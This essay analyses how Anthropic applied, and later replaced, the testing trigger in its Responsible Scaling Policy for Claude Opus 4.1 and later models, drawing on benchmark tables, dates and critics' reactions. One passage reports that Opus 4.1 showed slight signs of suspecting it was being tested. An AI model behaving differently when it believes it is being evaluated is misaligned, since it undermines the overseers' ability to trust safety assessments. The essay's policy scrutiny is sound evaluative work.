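The most worrying results came from the human trials. Participants who planned a biological weapon using only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. This was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times, but close enough that the company couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3. It was more confident that the model didn't need ASL-4.

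As with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the forecasts are the least detailed part of the public record. For hacking, Anthropic said little more than that it expected further improvements. I would not disqualify the baseline for that, since the internal report may contain more.

Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time, so either could count as the "last" model. Comparing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4 makes more sense, because Opus 4 was the stronger of the two and Anthropic had already fully assessed it. Opus 4.1 would look like a bigger step up from Sonnet 4.

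### Counting the days

Anthropic released Opus 4 on May 22, 2025 and Opus 4.1 on August 5, 75 days later. The six months, counted from the release of Opus 4, would have ended on November 22.

The count should ideally start when Anthropic finished testing Opus 4. Anthropic hasn't published that date, but less than six months had passed by August 5 whatever the date was. For six months to have passed, testing must have ended by February 5, before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the system card, Anthropic trained Opus 4 on web data from as late as March 2025, so it can't have finished testing the model in February. Counting from March 1, which is earlier than testing could have ended, gives only 157 days.

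Even if one rejects the Opus 4 assessment and counts from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4.1 came 162 days later, which is less than six months. The six-month criterion therefore clearly didn't apply. Opus 4.1 is the only one of the three releases for which the dates make this so clear.

### The voluntary tests

Anthropic described its tests of Opus 4.1 as voluntary and used only automated ones. It skipped tests that were already saturated, which is sensible, since they can't register much improvement. The main results were:

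| Test | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks, average solved | 16.6 of 42 | 18.4 of 42 | More than 21 |
| Cybench hacking challenges | 16 of 35 | 18 of 35 | None |
| Creative biology questions | 0.47 | 0.48 | None |
| Long virology task 1 | 0.84 | 0.86 | Above 0.80 indicates ASL-3 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.72 | 0.67 | Above 0.80 indicates ASL-3 |
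| Speeding up low-level code, best run | 72.65x | 58.47x | Neither reached it |
| Forecasting error, best run (lower is better) | 6.15 | 6.541 | Neither reached it |
| Improving a weaker model on a text task, best run | 0.625 | 0.425 | 0.9 |
| Speeding up language model training | 2.993x | 2.837x | 4x |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot, best run | 1.25 | 1.183 | 1 |
| Writing a compiler, basic tests passed | 64.44% | 74.4% | 90% |
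| Writing a compiler, advanced tests passed | 9.44% | 6.81% | 90% |

The last seven rows cover six AI research tasks. Opus 4.1 did worse on five of them and had mixed results on the sixth, the compiler task. Anthropic describes the scores as "slightly lower" in a few cases, which understates the declines. The text task score fell by about a third, and the speedup of low-level code fell by about a fifth.

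I doubt the upgrade was really worse at AI research. Four of these figures come from the best run in a batch, which depends a lot on luck and the number of attempts. Anthropic attributed the declines to normal fluctuation, which is plausible, although it gave no error ranges for these tasks. If luck can explain a fall of a third, it can also explain most of the small rises in the table.

The two documents on Opus 4 and its upgrade give a rough idea of how noisy the tests are. Opus 4 scored 0.45 on creative biology in May and 0.47 in August, a larger change than the difference between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

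Cybench has the same problem. In May, Opus 4 solved 22 of the 39 challenges Anthropic ran from the benchmark's 40. The addendum reports that it solved 16 of 35, but any 35 of the 40 would include at least 17 of the 22 it had solved in May. Anthropic must therefore have rerun the model or changed how it ran or scored the challenges. Opus 4's result changed by at least one challenge with no change of model, and Opus 4.1 beat it by only two.

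### Was the gain below 4x?

The hard software tasks best suit the break-even check because their scores are averaged over repeated runs and neither model is near the maximum score. Opus 4.1 solved 1.8 more of the 42 problems on average, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. That gain corresponds to a 4x or larger increase in compute only if each doubling adds about 2.1 points or less.

Anthropic hasn't published the slope, but its earlier scores suggest that it is unlikely to be that flat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 9.65 problems on this test in February, and Opus 4 averaged 16.6 in May, a rise of 16.5 points. If doubling compute added only 2.1 points, Opus 4 would have been nearly eight doublings ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or more than 200x the compute. At the policy's estimate of 35x a year, that is about 18 months of progress, but the two releases were 87 days apart. The true slope is probably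 steeper, which would put Opus 4.1 well below 4x.

This is not proof, partly because the scores are noisy. In May, Anthropic averaged the score over ten runs. If it did the same in August, the difference between the models would have a standard error of up to about 1.4 problems. If the true gain was 3.2 problems instead of 1.8, Opus 4.1 would reach 4x provided that Opus 4 was about 20x ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That is a lot for three months, but not absurd for a jump from a mid-sized model to Anthropic's largest. The calculation also assumes that scores rise in a straight line, and it covers only coding.

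Other measurements are consistent with this. Willison listed Anthropic's launch scores for both models. With the upgrade, the score on GPQA Diamond, a science test, rose from 79.6% to 80.9%. At Epoch's slope for that test, this gain corresponds to about 1.3x, though the slope may be flatter at such high scores. On one test of using tools to handle airline bookings, the score fell from 59.6% to 56.0%.

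Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks shows almost no change. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.1 (27k thinking)* (2025) gives Opus 4.1 141 points, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4 (16k thinking)* (2025) gives Opus 4 140. On the rough conversion used earlier, a fourfold gain is worth about 3 to 6 points, so one point is a gain of about 1.3x to 1.6x. Epoch AI also estimates that the best models were improving by 14 points a year, or about 3 points in 75 days, which is more than the one-point gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.1. The comparison is uncertain because Epoch let the newer model think for up to 27,000 tokens and the older one for only 16,000, and because its 90% intervals for other leading models of the period are about three points wide or more.

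METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists time horizons of 86 minutes for Opus 4 and 114 minutes for Opus 4.1 on METR's original set of tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. On those tasks, time horizons had doubled about every 165 days since 2023, so the upgrade equaled about 67 days of progress at that rate. If Effective Compute grows 35x a year, 67 days corresponds to an increase of about 1.9x.

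By the same calculation, a fourfold gain would have meant a time horizon of about 156 minutes. METR's interval for Opus 4.1 runs from 56 to 215 minutes, so this estimate alone can't rule out a fourfold gain. METR later revised its estimate for Opus 4 to 101 minutes using a larger set of tasks, but it didn't retest Opus 4.1. Comparing Opus 4.1's 114 minutes with Opus 4's 101 would therefore mix results from two sets of tasks.

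All of these estimates count gains from post-training. Anthropic's case is even easier to make on the narrow reading of the criterion, which counts only pretraining. Anthropic calls Opus 4.1 an updated version of Opus 4 and wrote that it had built the model in a way that should leave its behaviour largely similar. That sounds like further training of the same pretrained model, in which case the pretraining gain was about 1x.

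The finding is very probably correct on either reading, but outsiders have to infer that from other people's measurements, although Anthropic could have published a number.

### Which tests Anthropic skipped

Anthropic was open about what it left out:

- human trials of weapons planning
- red-teaming by experts
- the second of its two suites of AI research tasks
- the survey asking its own staff how useful the model was for their research
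- new testing by government partners before release

Some of these would have added little. The human trials mainly concern the ASL-3 threshold, and Anthropic was already applying ASL-3. Opus 4 had scored 0.355 on the second research suite, well below the 0.6 at which Anthropic would have looked more closely. In the staff survey, none of the four researchers thought Opus 4 could replace a junior colleague. A small upgrade was unlikely to change either result.

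Skipping the expert red-teaming is harder to defend, because part of it addressed the open question. In May, a bioengineering and biosecurity expert spent two days examining whether Opus 4 could help other experts design new biological threats, which bears on ASL-4. The expert found that the model helped in at least one place, but no more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did without its refusal training. Repeating this exercise with Opus 4.1 would have taken much less work than a human trial, and it would have been the most direct check on whether the new model needed stronger protections.

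The cyber testing was also narrow. Anthropic said in May that its key indicators of catastrophic risk were attacks on networks of several machines, but the only cyber score in the addendum is for Cybench, a set of public competition problems. Anthropic was free to run fewer cyber tests because no formal threshold depends on the results, but it published results from the less informative kind of test.

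Anthropic also ran a shorter check of the model's behaviour and noticed what seemed to be a slight increase in signs that Opus 4.1 suspected it was being tested. The level was low, similar to Claude Sonnet 4's, but Anthropic acknowledged that such suspicion could make its assessments less valid.

### Did the tests come before the finding?

Anthropic described the results as "consistent with" a model below the trigger. This claim is fair but weak, because results this noisy would also be consistent with a model slightly above the trigger. To show that the gain was less than 4x, Anthropic needed to convert the scores into Effective Compute, but the addendum contains no such conversion.

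Anthropic also argued that the improvements were "incremental rather than transformative" and that no result suggested the model was approaching a higher risk threshold. This reasoning replaces the policy's test with an easier one, because a model that gained 5x in Effective Compute would need a comprehensive assessment even if it were not transformative and were far from ASL-4.

The order of events is unclear too. Anthropic wrote that new evaluations were not required and that it "nevertheless" ran voluntary tests, which suggests that it made the finding first. But the fourfold criterion is about performance on automated tests, so Anthropic needed some measurement to apply it. If it took that measurement before the voluntary tests, it has not published the basis for the finding. That basis may have been an internal set of benchmarks, a comparison of pretraining loss, or the knowledge that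 the two models shared a pretrained base.

Alternatively, the published tests may have been the measurement. In that case they were the preliminary assessment that the policy requires, so they weren't really voluntary. It would also have been circular to decide that no testing was needed and then use the tests to support that decision.

I don't think either possibility means Anthropic got the answer wrong. A company that has just finetuned its own model for a few weeks has a good idea of how much changed. But the policy calls for an assessment, and readers can't tell what it consisted of.

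### Reactions to the finding

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agreed with the decision. He thought most of the differences between the two models looked like measurement error and random fluctuation, and that Opus 4.1 very clearly didn't need ASL-4. Before seeing results, he would have thought it extremely unlikely that a small upgrade would cross another important threshold so soon after the move to ASL-3.

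He was less happy with the rule. He wrote that the criteria "seem a little loose" in practice, and suggested that Anthropic presumably agreed, since it had run tests that its rules didn't require. Anthropic may simply have wanted the data, which is closer to its stated reasons of tracking the model's progress and checking its safety assumptions.

The fourfold criterion is loose. By the policy's estimate, 75 days of average progress across the field would produce a gain of about 2.1x, so Opus 4.1 could have matched that pace and still fallen well short of fourfold.

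Willison thought the safety measurements in the addendum, like the public benchmarks, had barely changed. Some independent testers also found little overall improvement. Mowshowitz quoted one who saw no improvement on a machine learning benchmark called WeirdML. Another found the two models equal on average at online research, with the new one better on numerical tasks and worse at qualitative reasoning.

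Programmers were more impressed, and their reports are the best evidence against Anthropic's finding. In its announcement, Anthropic quoted the coding company Windsurf, which measured a gain of one standard deviation on its test of junior developer work. Windsurf compared this to the jump from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had fully assessed. Mowshowitz thought a jump of that size would be "kind of a big deal". His post also includes reports of developers finishing tasks up to 50% faster, with 45% fewer tool calls.

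Anthropic's tests don't support the comparison. On the hard software tasks, Sonnet 4 solved 5.75 more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about three times the gain of Opus 4.1 over Opus 4. But pass rates miss some improvements. For example, a model that solves the same problems in half the time gets the same score, even though it is more useful to a programmer and possibly to an attacker.

Mowshowitz pointed out that user reports also call for some caution. Anthropic changed the instructions it gives Claude in its app around the same time, so some people may have been reacting to that change.

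### The case for light testing

The best argument for testing Opus 4.1 lightly is that Anthropic had already prepared for the threshold the model was most likely to cross. Opus 4 might have reached the first CBRN threshold, so Anthropic was treating it as though it had. A slightly better model under the same protections adds little risk from amateurs, as long as the protections work.

Opus 4.1 is far from the next CBRN threshold, which Anthropic defines as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons programme. On four of the six computational biology tasks related to this threshold, the model scored below the level Anthropic set for clearly ruling the ability out. A gain of a few points on a coding test is not enough to reach the threshold.

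For AI research, the next threshold is the ability to do the full job of an entry-level researcher. A model that reached it would need ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.1 already had, and Anthropic would need to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing its own goals. Failing to notice that Opus 4.1 had reached the threshold would still be serious, but its weights would already have the required protection.

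A month of human trials on a minor upgrade would also have taken staff and outside experts away from the models that needed them more. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.1, it was already promising much larger improvements within weeks. In the policy's introduction, Anthropic argues for matching safeguards to risk so that it can put its resources where they matter most, and the same reasoning applies to testing.

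The danger is that small upgrades add up. In May, when Anthropic compared Opus 4's creative biology score with an older model's, it warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual changes hide the crossing of an important threshold. Opus 4.1 was 2.6 problems short of the threshold on the hard software tasks, so two more upgrades of the same size would take a model past it. The policy's fixed baseline guards against this, as long as Anthropic keeps comparing new models with Opus 4 and doesn't reset the baseline to Opus 4.1, which it tested only lightly.

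The argument would also be much weaker for an equally small upgrade to Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had kept at ASL-2. That model scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two long virology tasks, within the range where Anthropic calls for additional evaluation. Without stronger protections in place, an error of a few points on those tasks could have mattered more than any of the changes in Opus 4.1.

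## How later Claude releases were judged and the test was replaced

Anthropic faced a riskier version of the same decision when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, within two months of Opus 4.1. Its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, had only ASL-2 protections. If Anthropic had underestimated the upgrade and kept those protections, a more dangerous model could have reached the public without the stronger safeguards. Anthropic instead released Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3 as a precaution.

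### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its missing baseline

Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 was not notably more capable, so the policy didn't require a comprehensive assessment. The company quoted both criteria word for word, including the sentence about calendar time that it had left out of the Opus 4.1 addendum. It also recorded that the RSO had overseen the decision.

However, it didn't name a baseline. The card compares Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 can't be the baseline because Anthropic had tested it only lightly. That leaves Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had fully assessed together in May. At most 131 days had passed since their release, so the six-month criterion almost certainly didn't apply with either as the baseline.

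The choice of baseline matters much more for the fourfold criterion. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89 and 0.88 on the two long virology tasks, at least 24 points above Sonnet 4 on each. A gain that large represents less than a fourfold increase in compute only if each doubling adds more than 12 points. Against Opus 4, the gains were about 5 and 13 points, so each doubling would need to add only more than about 2.5 and 6.5 points. These figures are rough, since Anthropic used the best of five attempts for Sonnet 4.5 and may have scored the older models differently. But they suggest that the finding is much easier to defend against Opus 4.

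Opus 4 is also the more sensible choice, because it was the strongest model Anthropic had fully assessed. Sonnet 4.5's results on the other biology tests were mixed compared with those of the Opus models. It did slightly better at designing DNA fragments to get past DNA suppliers' screening, and it improved on two of the six computational biology tasks. But it scored 39.7% on virology questions with images, below Opus 4 (41.1%) and Opus 4.1 (42.9%). The finding was probably right, but Anthropic gave no Effective Compute figure when it explained the decision.

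Anthropic then ran automated tests on several snapshots, including versions without refusal training, but skipped human trials and red-teaming by outside experts. Skipping these was reasonable for ASL-3, because Anthropic had already applied the ASL-3 protections. The evidence on ASL-4 was weaker. Sonnet 4.5 scored clearly below the rule-out level on three of the six computational biology tasks, compared with four for Opus 4.1. Anthropic still described Sonnet 4.5 as "well below" the ASL-4 thresholds.

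Opus 4.1, the previous release, had done worse than Opus 4 on the second virology task. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, Anthropic attributed the low score to not having used a version without refusal training. The score may therefore have reflected the model's refusals as well as its ability, which makes it unreliable evidence that Opus 4.1 was no better at virology.

### The same phrase, two different outcomes

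The next three cards with a published account of the decision are less explicit about the trigger.

| Model | Released | Criterion given | Baseline named | Testing | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Both quoted, neither met | No | Automated | ASL-3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | None | No | Automated | ASL-2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | None, only "strong performance" | No | Full | ASL-3 |
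| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | None, only "strong performance" | No | Full | ASL-3 |

For Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, Anthropic did not assess whether the trigger had been met and instead ran automated tests to confirm that ASL-2 was enough. The model performed about as well as Sonnet 4, which was also under ASL-2. It came out less than six months after the May assessments, so Anthropic could easily have justified a finding that it fell below the trigger.

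Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.5 "showed strong performance across many evaluations" and "thus warranted a comprehensive assessment". Two months earlier, it had described Sonnet 4.5's performance in almost the same words but concluded that the model did not need a comprehensive assessment. Strong performance isn't one of the policy's criteria, and it can't explain why Anthropic treated the two models differently.

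Anthropic was already correcting the Opus 4.5 system card on November 24, 2025, 186 days after it released Opus 4 and longer after it finished testing that model. If Opus 4 was still the baseline, the six-month criterion required a full assessment of Opus 4.5 however small the improvement, and Anthropic could have explained its decision by citing two dates.

The assessment of Opus 4.6 is harder to explain. Anthropic repeated the sentence about strong performance, but this model came less than three months after Opus 4.5, the new baseline. Because six months had not passed, the policy required an assessment only if the gain was at least 4x or the RSO ordered one. Anthropic trained both models on web data up to May 2025, which suggests but doesn't prove that they shared a pretrained model. If they did, a fourfold gain is plausible only on the broad reading that counts post-training. Otherwise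 the assessment was probably voluntary.

### What the full assessment of Opus 4.5 found

The Opus 4.5 assessment is also evidence of what light testing can miss. On most of the automated biology tests, Opus 4.5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. On the long virology tasks, one score fell from 0.89 to 0.845 while the other rose from 0.88 to 0.912. Someone looking only at these numbers might have called Opus 4.5 another small upgrade.

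The results were different in a trial where human experts had to write a complete plan for making a difficult virus. Anthropic found that Opus 4.5 was "meaningfully more helpful" to them than earlier models, with much higher scores and fewer critical errors, but the plans still contained mistakes that would have caused the plans to fail. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the next CBRN threshold, but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

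This shows that a trigger measured by automated tests can miss the kind of improvement that the full assessment is meant to catch. The decision on Sonnet 4.5 may still have been right, since Opus 4.5 was a different model.

The AI research threshold was also becoming difficult to rule out. Anthropic could do so easily for models that scored below certain levels on benchmarks, but Opus 4.5 had just about reached those levels. The company therefore relied partly on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

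For Opus 4.6, none of 16 employees thought so with current or near-future tools, but some felt it would be possible with sufficiently powerful software around the model. On one automated test, the model scored more than twice as high with an experimental setup as with Anthropic's standard one.

Anthropic responded by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. The reports would meet the standard for models that had crossed the AI research threshold, so the company would no longer have to decide whether a model had crossed it. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026. Two weeks later, regular risk reporting became a central part of the policy.

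### Version 3.0 replaces the trigger

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026, one week after the date on Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. It no longer includes the preliminary assessment, the comprehensive assessment or either criterion for "notably more capable". The 4x and six-month figures now appear only in the change log.

In their place, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's publicly available models, along with any internal models that pose significant extra risks. For each model, the report must include test results, the safeguards in place and how well they work. Anthropic must also give its view of the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

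Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, assesses catastrophic risk based on both the models' capabilities and what the company does to limit the danger. The old comprehensive assessment covered only capabilities.

Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each release. But if a new public model is "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in the latest report, the company must publish a discussion, in the system card or elsewhere, of how the model changes that report's analysis.

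Anthropic doesn't define "significantly more capable". The policy gives no multiple of Effective Compute, list of tests or number of months. It also drops the old fourfold criterion's limit to areas relevant to catastrophic risk. The duty applies to a model that "we determine" is significantly more capable, so it depends on the company's own judgment. An outsider with good evidence of a fivefold gain could criticise that judgment, but couldn't cite a numerical threshold in the policy that the model had passed.

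The new rule also changed what Anthropic must do when a model meets the test, from doing more testing to publishing more analysis. A serious analysis would normally need new tests, and the policy commits Anthropic to significant effort in investigating the case for risk. But the policy no longer lists assessment steps that Anthropic must complete when a particular model meets the trigger.

### Changes up to version 3.4

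Anthropic revised the policy four times in the following months. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, still leaves "significantly more capable" undefined. It now compares a new model with all models whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in system cards, instead of with the latest Risk Report. The change log attributes a revision of these individual updates to version 3.3, from May.

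Version 3.4 also lets a Risk Report stop at a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic made this change so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. The main differences from the old rule are:

| | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Last model with a comprehensive assessment | Models in the latest Risk Report | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed |
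| Measure | 4x in Effective Compute, or six months of improvements | "Significantly more capable", undefined | The same phrase, still undefined |
| What follows | Comprehensive assessment | Published discussion of the model | Published analysis of the model's risks |
| Time limit | Six months, then ideally about one more to finish | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | The same, with a coverage date up to 30 days earlier |
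| Duty to publish | Summaries of Capability Reports, plus "key information" | Risk Reports with redactions | The same, with every redaction disclosed |
| Outside review | Yearly check of procedures | Yearly check, plus review of some Risk Reports | The same, plus review whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks |

The fixed schedule is an improvement. In 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman complained that he couldn't find a clear promise of an assessment at least every six months. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report on schedule even if it decides that no recent model was a significant advance, though a Risk Report isn't the same as the assessment he wanted.

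A model can still go more than six months after its release without being covered by a Risk Report. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on July 2 and publishes a Risk Report on July 31 with a coverage date of July 1. The next report may not come out until January 31, almost seven months after the model's release. The policy doesn't require a separate analysis before then unless the model is significantly more capable than its predecessors. The old rule allowed a similar gap.

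Version 3.4 covers internal models more closely than before. If Anthropic determines that one could pose misalignment or automated research risks significantly beyond those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. This duty depends on the model's risk, whereas the duty for public models depends on capability.

### An invented sequence of three releases

In effect, version 3.4 compares a new model with the most capable one whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, rather than the last one it fully assessed. Suppose a company fully assesses a model called Ash in January and then releases three more, publishing a risk analysis with every release. The policy gives no figure for a significant gain, so the company sets the threshold at 2x.

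| Release | Month | Effective Compute relative to Ash | Old rule | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | March | 3x | Below the trigger | 3x the best analysed model, so the company owes an analysis |
| Cedar | May | 5x | Above 4x, so the company owes a full assessment | About 1.7x Birch, so it owes nothing extra |
| Dogwood, a small model | December | 2.5x | Seven months after Cedar, so it owes a full assessment | Half of Cedar, so it owes nothing extra |

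The new rule does better with Birch and Dogwood. The old rule would have let Birch through because it fell short of 4x, even though it is a large improvement. Dogwood is much weaker than a model the company has already assessed, so a month of human trials on it would probably be a waste.

Cedar is worrying because it has five times the Effective Compute of the last model the company thoroughly tested, yet the new rule doesn't single it out, since Birch had already raised the baseline. If the company keeps releasing 1.7x upgrades and publishes a short analysis with each one, no single release will be significantly more capable than the last. The old rule prevented this by keeping the baseline fixed.

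Version 3.0 also partly prevented this. Under that version, the company would compare Cedar with the models in its latest Risk Report, so if the report covered only Ash, Cedar would count as a fivefold gain. The wider comparison in version 3.4 saves the company from repeating an analysis it has already published, but it also lets the baseline rise more easily. The remaining protection is the next Risk Report, which must cover all three models if they are still publicly available.

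### The new comparison in practice

In its summer 2026 cards, Anthropic put the comparison near the start. It wrote that Claude Mythos 5 "advances our capability frontier" and was the most capable model it had trained. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which followed on June 30, didn't advance the frontier compared with the more capable Opus and Mythos models. Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, came on July 24. Anthropic found that it was "not more capable overall" than Claude Fable 5, its most capable model for general use.

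These statements are better than the vague ones about Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The Opus 5 card names the model used for comparison, so outsiders can look up scores for both and form an opinion. Version 3.4 doesn't require Anthropic to publish a negative finding, so Anthropic did this voluntarily, as it did with Opus 4.1.

The company had taken the same approach with Opus 4.8, judging that it didn't advance the frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. The Mythos Preview card contains a capability index. Such an index could help quantify "significantly more capable", but the policy doesn't specify an index or how large a gain would count.

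A new model could be worse than the leading one at most things and still be better at designing proteins or breaking into networks. The old fourfold criterion at least directed attention to these risky areas. Under the new policy's "overall" standard, Anthropic decides whether a strength in one area makes the whole model significantly more capable.

Risk also depends on more than capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block help with high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and Anthropic offers it only to a small number of trusted partners. A capability test would rate them the same, but giving everyone access to Mythos 5 would be more dangerous than doing so with Fable 5.

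The same problem arises when only a few customers can use the best model. A weaker model could still give the general public more dangerous help than they could get before, even if it doesn't advance the company's frontier. Comparing Opus 5 with another general-access model avoids part of this problem, but the two models' safeguards also matter.

Sonnet 5 shows that a model behind the frontier can still be riskier than the one it replaces. Anthropic found that Sonnet 5's alignment risk, the danger from the model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend, was very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A customer upgrading from Sonnet 4.6 may care more about that comparison than about how Sonnet 5 ranks against Mythos 5.

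The frontier question is easier to answer for some later releases. Anthropic presented Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, as an advance in coding, knowledge work and problem-solving. The review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* called Fable 5.1 the most capable publicly available model in the world at its release, "by a healthy margin". It also pointed readers to Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, so they had a recent account of the company's overall risk as well as the card.

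Anthropic (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, as a faster, cheaper complement to Claude Opus 5.5. The old six-month criterion could have required a full assessment of such a model simply because enough time had passed. A comparison with the company's strongest models is much less likely to require extra work.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic didn't discuss either criterion of the old trigger when it explained version 3.0. Its main complaint was that the Capability Thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models could now pass most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high.

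Anthropic had supported a large trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. This is a good argument against tying full assessments to individual models. If the best evidence takes longer to collect than the gap between releases, a rule that requires a complete assessment in about a month will lead to assessments based on weaker evidence.

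Anthropic's other reasons concerned what would happen after a model crossed a threshold. The company had put the ASL-3 protections in place by itself, but thought it might be impossible to meet the higher levels without help from governments and other developers. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". The US government had also shown little interest in safety rules. Anthropic chose to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

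These reasons support changing the thresholds and required safeguards, but they don't explain why Anthropic had to drop a numerical trigger for testing, which it could have kept alongside the Risk Reports. The most generous explanation is that the regular reports made the trigger less necessary, since Anthropic would now review all its public models at least every six months.

### GovAI's analysis

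GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a detailed response by Williams and Freund, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. They were rather negative at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. They became more positive after studying the policy more closely. They thought it was better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain promises it wouldn't keep.

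They also described a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive protections or even pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. The testing trigger created a similar but milder incentive, because calling a model notably more capable meant weeks of extra work. Under version 3, calling a model significantly more capable only requires the company to publish an analysis. Anthropic therefore has less to gain from avoiding the label, which may make its judgments more honest even though the label is vaguer.

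Williams and Freund praised the Risk Reports for covering internal models and for explaining why Anthropic decided to go ahead. They wrote that no other leading AI developer did this in a structured way. Their main concern was that Anthropic would still be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact.

Version 3.0 requires outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. This threshold is close to the old one for dramatically faster research and far above the old trigger for a comprehensive assessment.

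Anthropic has since conceded that even this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, for a combined 9x. Double that progress in a year would mean about 81x (9 × 9). AI must also plausibly have caused much of the acceleration, and the acceleration must seem likely to continue. Alternatively, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

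In April 2026, about a month after GovAI's analysis, Anthropic expanded outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of any Risk Report. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and who see the report with almost nothing removed. Reviewers therefore get the kind of access that Stein-Perlman and METR's staff had wanted in 2024, but the Trust can also request a review that stays private.

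Williams and Freund suggested a further step, requiring the Board to approve the release of any model above a certain capability level. Anthropic would then need to define that level in advance, which it has not done for the new trigger.

The harshest criticism came from the blogger thezvi, who wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also thought that flexibility was the new policy's basic design principle, and that its exact wording therefore mattered less than usual. That is the main drawback of the change for anyone checking a particular release, because under the old rule they could at least count the months and argue about whether the model met the 4x threshold.
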